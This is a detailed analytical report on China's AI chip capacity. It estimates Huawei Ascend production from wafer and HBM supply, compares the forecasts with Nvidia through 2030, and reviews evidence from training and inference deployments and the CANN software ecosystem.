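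The measurements come from a few cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that their absolute numbers are approximate. Process-flow studies, such as TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, also reconstruct which patterning technique the factory used for each layer, but they do not show whether ASML or a Chinese competitor made the machines.

Chips take months to get from the factory to a customer, and stockpiled parts may be much older. The TSMC dies in the 910C are evidence of what Huawei bought in 2024, even though customers received the chips in 2025.

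The largest gap in teardown evidence is yield and, with it, production volume. Analysts can buy only working chips, so a Kirin from a wafer with 80% good dies looks the same as one from a wafer with 20%. Global Times gives Huawei's own figure of more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, which teardowns cannot confirm or refute.

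## Production models: how many AI chips China can make

Neither Huawei nor its suppliers publish how many Ascend chips they make. Analysts estimate the number by tracing production from blank wafers to working dies to finished accelerators with memory attached. Most of the inputs come from leaks, suppliers' accounts and educated guesses, so the estimates can differ widely, even for past years.

### From wafers to finished chips

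The calculation starts from wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that a factory puts into production each month. For processors it runs:

chips = wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

The same calculation for memory gives the number of chips that the available HBM could equip. The scarcer input limits production, so the estimate is the lower of the two results.

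Take the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 that Huawei designed for training models and generating answers. Its smaller version, with 96 gigabytes of memory, has four HBM stacks of eight memory dies each. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a processor wafer yields enough dies for nearly 40 chips. Now assume that a memory wafer holds 400 dies and that a fifth of the finished stacks work:

- 400 dies ÷ 8 per stack = 50 stacks
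- 50 stacks × 20% = 10 working stacks
- 10 stacks ÷ 4 per chip = 2.5 chips

Each processor wafer then needs about 16 memory wafers. If 70% of the stacks worked, each processor wafer would need fewer than five. A country can therefore have plenty of processor dies and still ship few accelerators because it lacks memory.

### The foreign stockpiles and the forecasts of 2025

Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 depended heavily on parts bought abroad. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The report counted more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of the controls, and 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in China. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of these stacks directly, including 7 million in the month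 between the announcement of US memory controls in December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. A 910C uses two dies and eight stacks, so the dies would have been enough for about 1.45 million chips and the memory for about 1.6 million.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to replace the TSMC dies without much trouble. They estimated it could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. Memory was harder to replace. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends that year without more foreign HBM, but thought it could make more than 5 million with enough memory. They also pointed out that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography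 machines or more access to TSMC.

They were right that memory would be scarce but underestimated Huawei's response. They had considered slower, cheaper memory and judged it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei probably used this kind of memory in the 950PR, and limited the chip mostly to prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's query. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but fewer memory reads than generating the answer, so Huawei could save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

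Huawei's own plans also changed. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei would make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and 100,000 of a successor with four dies, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). Those 700,000 chips would use 1.6 million dies (600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4), including some already in stock. By July 2026 the Wall Street Journal was reporting a plan for about 1.5 million chips, twice the 2025 total, of which about 750,000 would be Ascend 950s, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

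The two forecasts from September 2025 differed even for that year. Bloomberg's sources expected up to 1 million dies and about 300,000 910Cs, while the SemiAnalysis figures imply more than 1.4 million dies and more than twice as many 910Cs.

### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could supply in 2026 and added up the estimates. Its median total is 1.5 million Ascends, which the table converts to H100e.

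| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | | 0.59 | 880,000 |

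The 950 counts as 0.51 H100e, slightly more than half, because the H100's exact 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C does not handle 8-bit numbers natively, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts a system of 384 of these chips at roughly 300 PFLOPS, or about 780 trillion operations per second per chip, compared with 989 trillion for an H100. The older 910C therefore counts for more than the 950, which has much smaller dies. The 910C makes up 29% of the units but 39% of the computing power, and it depends on memory that Huawei can no longer legally buy.

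The 430,000 910Cs are what should be left of the stockpile:

1. Of the 13 million foreign stacks, 80% went to Huawei, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which needed about 6.1 million stacks. Packaging ruined a fifth of the chips, so production used up 7.6 million.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 survive packaging.

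Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved some of the stockpile. It estimated the smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung memory distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that shipments through these distributors had stopped.

By the same method, Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, totaling 23 million H100e. That is four times as many chips as Huawei, and they are on average almost seven times as powerful (3.9 H100e against 0.59). Huawei's 880,000 H100e is 3.8% of Nvidia's total, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI chip production, measured in computing power, so all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100e,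 or roughly 5% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips matches the Wall Street Journal's, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 950PRs from a press report of Huawei's target instead of calculating it from memory supply. The two also disagree about the mix of chips. The Journal's 750,000 seems to cover every kind of 950, while Epoch AI expects 1.07 million. If the Journal is right, some 750,000 of the total would have to be older chips, and Epoch AI's model does not leave enough foreign memory for that many.

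Shipments in the first half of 2026 leave the total of 1.5 million in doubt. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), so it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. At the first-half pace, the year's total would be about 1.14 million. Shipments could rise, because Huawei planned to ship the 950PR at full scale only from the middle of the year and the 950DT only in the fourth quarter. Demand is not the obstacle, since the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a single data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). That is half of the 950DT output in the production model for 2026.

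### CXMT's memory

CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM, but HBM is much harder to make. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) divides HBM production into the memory dies, the base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that holds the stack together. In 2025 CXMT's memory dies were three generations behind those of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and it lacked some of the equipment it needed to catch up.

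Claims about Chinese HBM have often been premature. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a report that CXMT had started making HBM2, an older generation, two years early. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had aimed to mass-produce the next generation, HBM3, in the first half of 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *중 CXMT, 韓 HBM3 추격 나서...내년 'MR-MUF' 방식 양산* (2025). TechInsights' Jeongdong Choe told ZDNet Korea that CXMT would struggle to reach a 40% yield by then and that real volume would come around the end of 2026. He was right, and CXMT's yield is still well below 40%.

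By December 2026 CXMT had started producing HBM3, but only a fifth of the output was usable, Hindustan Times reports. According to a September breakdown in the Korean newspaper Chosun, relayed by the Russian news item *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), 25 to 30% of CXMT's eight-layer stacks work at first and about 70% of those pass the final test, which leaves 18 to 21%. Most of the trouble comes from joining the dies. Each chip can contain about 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon.

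Small improvements in the yield of each layer would greatly increase the yield of the whole stack. If each layer has an 85% chance of being good, an eight-layer stack works 27% of the time (0.85^8). At 96% per layer, it works 72% of the time, close to the roughly 70% that The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report, gives for SK Hynix. CXMT could therefore improve quickly once its engineers find the main faults, but it is also moving on to HBM3E, a newer product that is harder to make. The same report puts CXMT's HBM3E yields at 20 to 30%, and one of Reuters' sources said the chip's performance in tests was closer to that of SK Hynix's HBM3.

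These yields imply a figure close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM will equip 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes five months from wafer start to finished chip, so wafers started after July do not count towards 2026. If production rises steadily, CXMT will start about 110,000 wafers in the twelve months to July 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of these and all of XMC's output, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's. Huawei would then get about 94,000 wafers. At 2.5 chips per wafer, as in the example above, that is enough for 235,000 chips before packaging losses.

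The estimate is thus consistent with a 20% yield, but only if everything else goes well. The example assumed 400 good memory dies per wafer. ZDNet Korea puts the yield of ordinary DRAM on CXMT's process at about 70%, and if similar losses occur before stacking, the total falls to about 165,000. Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production at XMC, and without XMC the total falls to about 145,000. If CXMT's volume production began only in the autumn, even fewer chips would reach customers by the end of the year.

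CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly into HBM. It earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026, as ordinary DRAM was in short supply worldwide. Each wafer it moves to HBM, where CXMT's yield is one fifth, is one it cannot sell as ordinary memory. High HBM prices in China offset part of this loss. The Standard reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. How much capacity CXMT gives to HBM will probably depend on government pressure as well as engineering.

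### Whether memory is the only limit

SMIC appears to have enough capacity to make the processors. At 40 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million 950s in the model need about 27,000 processor wafers. Even at a yield of 20%, they need about 60,000, or 5,000 a month. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

聯合新聞網 reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028 and would probably ease after about five years. The same article gives a lower figure for China's advanced capacity in 2025, about 30,000 wafers a month, and reports a plan to raise it above 500,000 by 2030. SMIC also has to use its advanced production lines to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

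The 950PR is the best evidence for Liang's view. If it does not use HBM, HBM cannot be limiting its production, yet Tom's Hardware reports that the planned 750,000 will not meet demand. The most likely limit is SMIC's supply of processor wafers. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, against about three for similar processes at TSMC. Chips finished in 2026 must therefore come from wafers that SMIC started by about April, when its N+3 process was still new. The 950DT, by contrast, is probably limited by HBM. Epoch AI describes its longer forecasts as upper bounds if processors or packaging turn out to be scarcer than memory.

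### Which assumptions matter most in 2026

The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the total of 880,000 H100e. The changes to the assumptions are deliberately large.

| Change | Huawei's 2026 output (H100e) | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| The 950PR needs real HBM after all, and none ships | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| No smuggled memory in 2025 or 2026 | 720,000 | 3.1% |
| CXMT and XMC make half as many working stacks | 820,000 | 3.6% |
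| Huawei received all of the 13 million foreign stacks | 1,090,000 | 4.7% |
| Chinese HBM output without the timing corrections | 1,240,000 | 5.4% |

The model makes two timing corrections. It includes the five-month delay, and it treats the SemiAnalysis wafer figures as the rate at the end of each year instead of applying them to the whole year. Together, these corrections cut the number of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. They are reasonable when production is rising so fast, but they affect the result much more than CXMT's exact yield does.

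The estimate would fall most if the 950PR uses HBM. The evidence that it doesn't is indirect, and Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's 950PR card with 112 gigabytes of HBM. None of these changes would bring Huawei's share above 6%.

### Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and the rest

Cambricon planned to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, including up to 300,000 of its two best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, which relays the figures from Bloomberg, also gives a yield of about 20% for its largest dies at SMIC. Cambricon has probably missed its production target. Its third-quarter revenue was 3.53 billion yuan, against the 6.26 billion that analysts expected, and Lianhe Zaobao's *季度营收远低于预期 中国晶片制造商寒武纪产能受限拖累增长* (2026) attributes the shortfall to limited manufacturing capacity and scarce memory. Cambricon still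 expects revenue of at least 13.5 billion yuan for the year, about twice its 2025 revenue. To triple its output with only twice the revenue, it would have to cut its average price per chip by a third, but it has been raising its prices.

Alibaba and Baidu are mass-producing AI chips they designed and preparing to list their chip businesses publicly, according to 聯合新聞網's *寒武紀上半年賺人民幣逾21億元 營收增幅逐季放緩* (2026). The article doesn't give output figures for either company, but it reports that all Chinese AI chipmakers suffer from insufficient capacity and low yields. The largest publicly known orders are from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which has pre-ordered 200,000 chips from Cambricon. ByteDance will also receive 100,000 chips this year from the smaller Iluvatar CoreX, twice as many as before, according to a source in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage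 bites* (2026).

These companies compete with Huawei for the same wafers and memory, so their plans cannot simply be added to Huawei's. Epoch AI accounts for this by assuming that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

Some forecasts for the whole country look far larger. The market researcher TrendForce expects shipments of 5 million high-end AI chips in China in 2026, up 83%, according to Global Times. This probably includes imports, because IDC's figures imply that all suppliers, including Nvidia, shipped about 2 million in the first half. The Swiss bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. UBS and Epoch AI could both be right, because Chinese chips can fill most of a home market that has few imports while Huawei still makes a small fraction of what Nvidia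 makes.

### From 2026 to 2030

For later years Epoch AI starts with what Huawei could do with Chinese HBM alone, and then adds more generous assumptions.

| Case | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | about 11 million | about 11% |
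| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The first two cases leave out chips without HBM. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese memory of every kind would be about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's. Huawei's roadmap shows no similar chip without HBM for later years, but Huawei could add one if memory stays scarce.

Epoch AI does not think the smuggling case is plausible and included it to show how large the gap is. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative.

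The 2030 case assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them, or 600,000, for HBM. That is 18 times the model's projected rate for CXMT and XMC at the end of 2026. It is also generous, since one of the higher outside estimates of China's total DRAM capacity in 2030 is 1.4 million wafers a month. The case also depends on the Ascend 980, whose specifications Huawei has not published. Epoch AI assumes that it will be eight times as fast as the 950, or about 4 H100e, so 12 to 18 million H100e would be 3 to 4.5 million chips. Nvidia's output in 2030 will presumably be much higher than in 2028, so the real share would be lower than the one in the table.

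#### Why the limit shifts from memory to the chips themselves

The gap between the two companies is the product of how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more computing power it attaches to each gigabyte. Counting only Chinese HBM on Huawei's side, Epoch AI estimates:

- 2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200 times the output
- 2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100 times the output

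CXMT can reduce the memory gap by building factories and raising yields, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, nearly seven times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. Its Rubin chip reaches 35 PFLOPS, 17.5 times as much as the 950. Huawei has brought forward the 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times. If the 960 doubles the 950's speed, as Huawei plans, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as the 960.

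Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, but most of the gain up to the Ascend 970 in 2028 will have to come from more silicon in each package, because SMIC's next process would raise transistor density by only about 20%. Larger dies have lower yields, and when a package with more silicon fails, it wastes more good parts. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, but on denser processes. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's stacked Feynman chips will have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre in 2028, compared with 137 million for that year's Ascend. The 970 should come close to the peak speed of the B200, which Nvidia launched in late 2024, so Huawei would then be about four years behind. Liang puts the present gap at only two years.

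The 2028 estimate depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia gives its Rubin Ultra chip, which Nvidia has yet to decide. Early reports said 1 terabyte, but newer ones suggest that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce worldwide. Epoch AI uses 256 gigabytes. At 1 terabyte, the same supply of memory would equip only a quarter as many of these chips, and Huawei's share would be several times higher. Huawei could also use less memory and more logic in each chip, but then it would need more wafers from SMIC.

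#### Counting memory bandwidth

The gap is narrower for work in which the processor mostly waits for data, such as generating answers. The 950DT reads from memory at 4 terabytes per second and the B300 at 8, a twofold gap instead of a nearly sevenfold one. Epoch AI therefore also counts output in units of the H100's memory bandwidth (3.35 terabytes per second). With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would ship 0.3 million of these units in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 1.4% and 3.2% of Nvidia's output. Measured by computing power, Huawei's percentages are about a third as large in both years.

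Including the chips with other memory raises the 2026 figure considerably. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, the 910C has 3.2 and the 950DT has 4. Weighted by bandwidth, the 1.5 million Ascends come to about 1.15 million units, or 5 to 6% of Nvidia's output. The 950PRs are half of the chips but supply less than a third of the bandwidth.

The Standard reports that by September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a card with its 950DT chip. At that price, the buyer gets roughly half as much bandwidth per dollar as from a B300, and about a sixth as much arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, half the price of a B300, which would make the two chips equal in bandwidth per dollar.

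## Deployment evidence: training and running AI models on Chinese chips

How useful these chips are depends on whether they are training a model or running it (inference), because the two jobs strain different parts of a chip. Chinese companies now run large models on Huawei's chips every day and have published how fast the models run. There is much less evidence that anyone outside Huawei has trained a leading language model on them.

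### What each job demands of a chip

In training, thousands of chips work together on one model. Each chip processes a share of the text and calculates how the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, should change. The chips then exchange results so that they all start the next step with the same weights. Training therefore needs a huge amount of arithmetic and fast links between chips. The chips must also be reliable, because one failure can stop the whole run. If each chip failed only once in five years on average, a run on 8,192 chips would stop about every five hours (43,800 hours ÷ 8,192) and have to restart from the last saved copy.

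Inference consists of prefill, which is mostly arithmetic, and decode, in which the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. Take the Ascend 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes per second and performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a model that uses 40 billion one-byte weights for each token:

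- Reading the weights: 40 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 10 milliseconds
- Calculating: 80 billion operations ÷ 1,000 trillion per second = 0.08 milliseconds

With a single user, the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators therefore group users into batches, so the chip reads the weights once and calculates the next token for everyone in the batch. Each user still has a separate KV cache, so memory speed remains a limit. A chip with weak arithmetic and fairly fast memory, like the 950DT, performs best in decode.

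### Linking many weak chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in a single rack. Each Ascend can do about a third as much arithmetic as a Blackwell GPU, but CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips, so it can do about 1.8 times as much as the NVL72. SemiAnalysis judged it more advanced than Nvidia's system on some measures. But CloudMatrix uses roughly four times as much electricity.

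All 384 chips can send data to one another at full speed simultaneously, a design called a non-blocking network. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot maintain this in its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 chips. That system arranges its chips in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in total. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

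| System | Chips | Link speed per chip | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | Late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | 2028 |

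The link speeds Epoch AI compiled do not all measure the same thing. Every Blackwell GPU in a rack can exchange data with the others at 0.9 terabytes per second, even when all do so at once. The SuperPoD's 1.0 terabytes per second is only the rate at which a chip can push data into the shared network. Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth, which is the capacity of the links between one half of the system and the other, so outsiders cannot tell how much the network's hierarchy slows traffic between distant chips. Each Blackwell GPU's connection drops to 0.1 terabytes per second outside the rack, so Nvidia relies on software to keep heavy traffic inside it.

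A SuperPoD suits work that programmers can divide so that most traffic stays between neighbouring chips. The best fit is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its weights into many groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Operators can spread the experts over dozens of chips, so that each chip holds fewer of them and has more memory left for serving users. The chips must then exchange messages constantly, but the messages are tiny, and Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes long. The rate at which a chip can send messages therefore matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Training spreads one calculation over far more chips, and the whole system waits for the slowest exchange, so congestion on the shared links causes longer delays.

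A larger system also has more switches and optical parts that can fail, and Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with 72 GPUs in a rack. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says more than 1,000 systems built with the 910C are already deployed, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). If each had all 384 chips, they would contain more than 384,000, a large share of all the 910Cs Huawei has made. The SuperPoDs with the 950DT, which Huawei intends mainly for training, were still in testing in December 2026. Xu expects volume shipments around the turn of the year.

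### Training on Chinese chips

Developers often do not disclose which chips they trained a model on. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded AI models in the company's public online library and found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of them. Among developers that do disclose their chips, Nvidia dominates in both China and the United States.

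The table lists the main cases of training on Chinese chips and the source of each claim. A model's size is its number of weights.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion (2025) | Huawei | 8,192 Ascends | Completed | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion (2025) | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascends | Completed at 30% utilisation | Huawei |
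| R2, size unknown (2025) | DeepSeek | Ascends, number unknown | Failed; DeepSeek returned to Nvidia | Press, from unnamed sources |
| GLM-Image, about 16 billion (2026) | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Ascends, number undisclosed | Completed | Zhipu and Huawei |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | Meituan | Specialised AI chips, reportedly its own | Completed | Meituan |

Huawei's papers on its Pangu models are the most detailed evidence. Huawei reports 30% utilisation for a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic went into calculations the model needed. That is respectable for a model of its size. The papers include enough engineering detail to make it credible that Huawei completed the training runs. But Huawei sells the Ascend chips it used and is the only source for the speeds, and its engineers know the chips better than any customer does.

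In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller Huawei model, were suspiciously similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied that it had built on another company's model. If the group was right, Pangu Pro MoE is weak evidence that Huawei can train a model on Ascend from scratch.

DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascends is the best-known test by a customer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the attempt. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and returned to Nvidia's chips for training. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow links and poor software. In Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, AI engineer Yuchen Jin had already called long-run reliability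 a critical weakness of Chinese chips. The failure is weak evidence about the 950DT, which did not exist at the time, and DeepSeek has published no account of what went wrong.

Zhipu's GLM-Image shows that a customer can complete a training run on Ascend, but it generates pictures and is a small fraction of the size of a leading language model. Zhipu seems to have trained its language models differently. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a study that found signs of Nvidia chips in the newest Zhipu model it examined. Soha also reports Meituan's claim that it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on clusters of specialised chips.

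Analysts who expect Chinese chips to do well in inference still expect leading developers to train on foreign ones. Deutsche Bank analyst Tenny Song considers advanced overseas computing power necessary for large-scale pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. Goldman Sachs thinks export controls affect leading-edge training most. Even in Chinese state media, industry analyst Xiang Ligang says that many inference tasks don't need high-end chips but training the largest models does (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*).

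### Running models on Ascend

Chinese chips have a longer and better record in inference than in training. TechRadar's *The beginning of the end?* reports that by February 2025 Huawei's cloud service was offering DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on Ascend chips, through a partnership with the start-up SiliconFlow. In DeepSeek's research from about that time, the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's inference speed.

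In June 2025 Huawei and SiliconFlow published a paper on serving R1 with CloudMatrix 384. They reported a prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second per chip and a decode speed of 1,943, with each user waiting no more than 50 milliseconds for each new token. At that limit each user got 20 tokens per second, so one chip served about 97 users. When they cut the limit to 15 milliseconds, decode speed fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. Each user then got 67 tokens per second, and one chip served only about eight users.

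The paper also divides these speeds by the chip's peak arithmetic speed, and on this measure the Ascend 910C beat published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. This measure favours the 910C in decode, because the chip reads from memory almost as fast as an H100 but has about a fifth less arithmetic speed. It would look less efficient in a chip-for-chip comparison. The authors also work for the companies that sell the chips and the service.

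TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Huawei customer, released the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the software that serves its V4.1 Flash model to the public. DeepSeek also published the newest figures available, about two hours of measurements from its live service that compare the 950DT with a rival identified only as "SM100", Nvidia's code for the Blackwell architecture.

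| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell | Ascend compared with Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Prefill tokens per second, per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode speed per chip | | | About 42% |
| Revenue per chip per hour | $17.60 | $47.50 | 37% |

The prefill speeds come from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* and the other figures from 聯合新聞網. TecnoAndroid puts the Ascend's decode speed at only about 30% of Blackwell's when both chips must respond to each user at the same speed. The 950DT has half of Blackwell's memory bandwidth, so decoding at 30 to 42% of Blackwell's speed means DeepSeek achieved most of the speed the memory allows. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng previously estimated that four Ascends matched one Blackwell, and these figures suggest it takes between two and a half and three and a half.

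The workload probably helped the Ascend. An average query contained about 98,000 tokens, but Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), a weaker source than the newspapers, reports that 97% of them were already in DeepSeek's cache. If so, the chips processed only about 2,900 new tokens per query. This pattern is common when a user keeps returning to the same long document or body of code. A service whose queries were mostly new text would need more arithmetic, and the gap with Blackwell would probably be wider.

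DeepSeek did not disclose its costs. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that without chip prices, energy use and maintenance costs, nobody can compare the profitability of the two systems. Song estimates DeepSeek's gross margin on Ascend at about 80% but treats this as an upper benchmark, because Huawei may charge DeepSeek less than other customers. If a 950DT card costs about $37,000, as quoted in September, and a Blackwell B300 costs about $40,000, the Blackwell would earn roughly two and a half times as much revenue per dollar spent on the chip. A Chinese company can't legally buy a Blackwell at that price, so the Ascend can be worth buying even if it earns less per dollar.

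Other companies will need more than DeepInfer to get the same results. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* explains that the release covers the core of the system, including communication between chips, memory management and scheduling. For a full online service, users must also provide a KV cache system, load balancing and a way to run prefill and decode separately. They also need the chips, and some companies that ordered 950DTs in the autumn must wait until the second half of 2027.

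### CANN against CUDA

Programmers need efficient kernels to approach a chip's peak speed. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular type of chip. Nvidia's customers have built up a large stock of kernels for its CUDA software platform, and most AI developers use them through PyTorch, a free programming framework. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, eleven years after CUDA. According to Epoch AI, the choice of inference software can change speed more than tenfold on identical hardware.

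The optimistic case for CANN is that a shortage of compute will improve it. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies tried to get the most out of its chips and exposed slow kernels and other faults, which Nvidia then fixed. Export controls push more Chinese work onto Ascend, and Chinese developers short of compute have a strong reason to tune their programs closely to the chip. The faults they report would help Huawei improve both CANN and its next chips. Epoch AI thinks this could work and adds that Chinese developers may be more willing than American ones to share design details with a chip supplier, since they often publish their models anyway.

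DeepSeek's work in 2026 is the best evidence for this argument. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of six of its tools, including TileLang, a language for writing kernels, and DeepEP, which handles traffic between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. According to Shan and Patel, DeepSeek provides demanding work and engineering skill in exchange for Huawei chips, which it cannot replace with chips from elsewhere. The two companies also optimised a system of 128 Ascend 950s together, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026).

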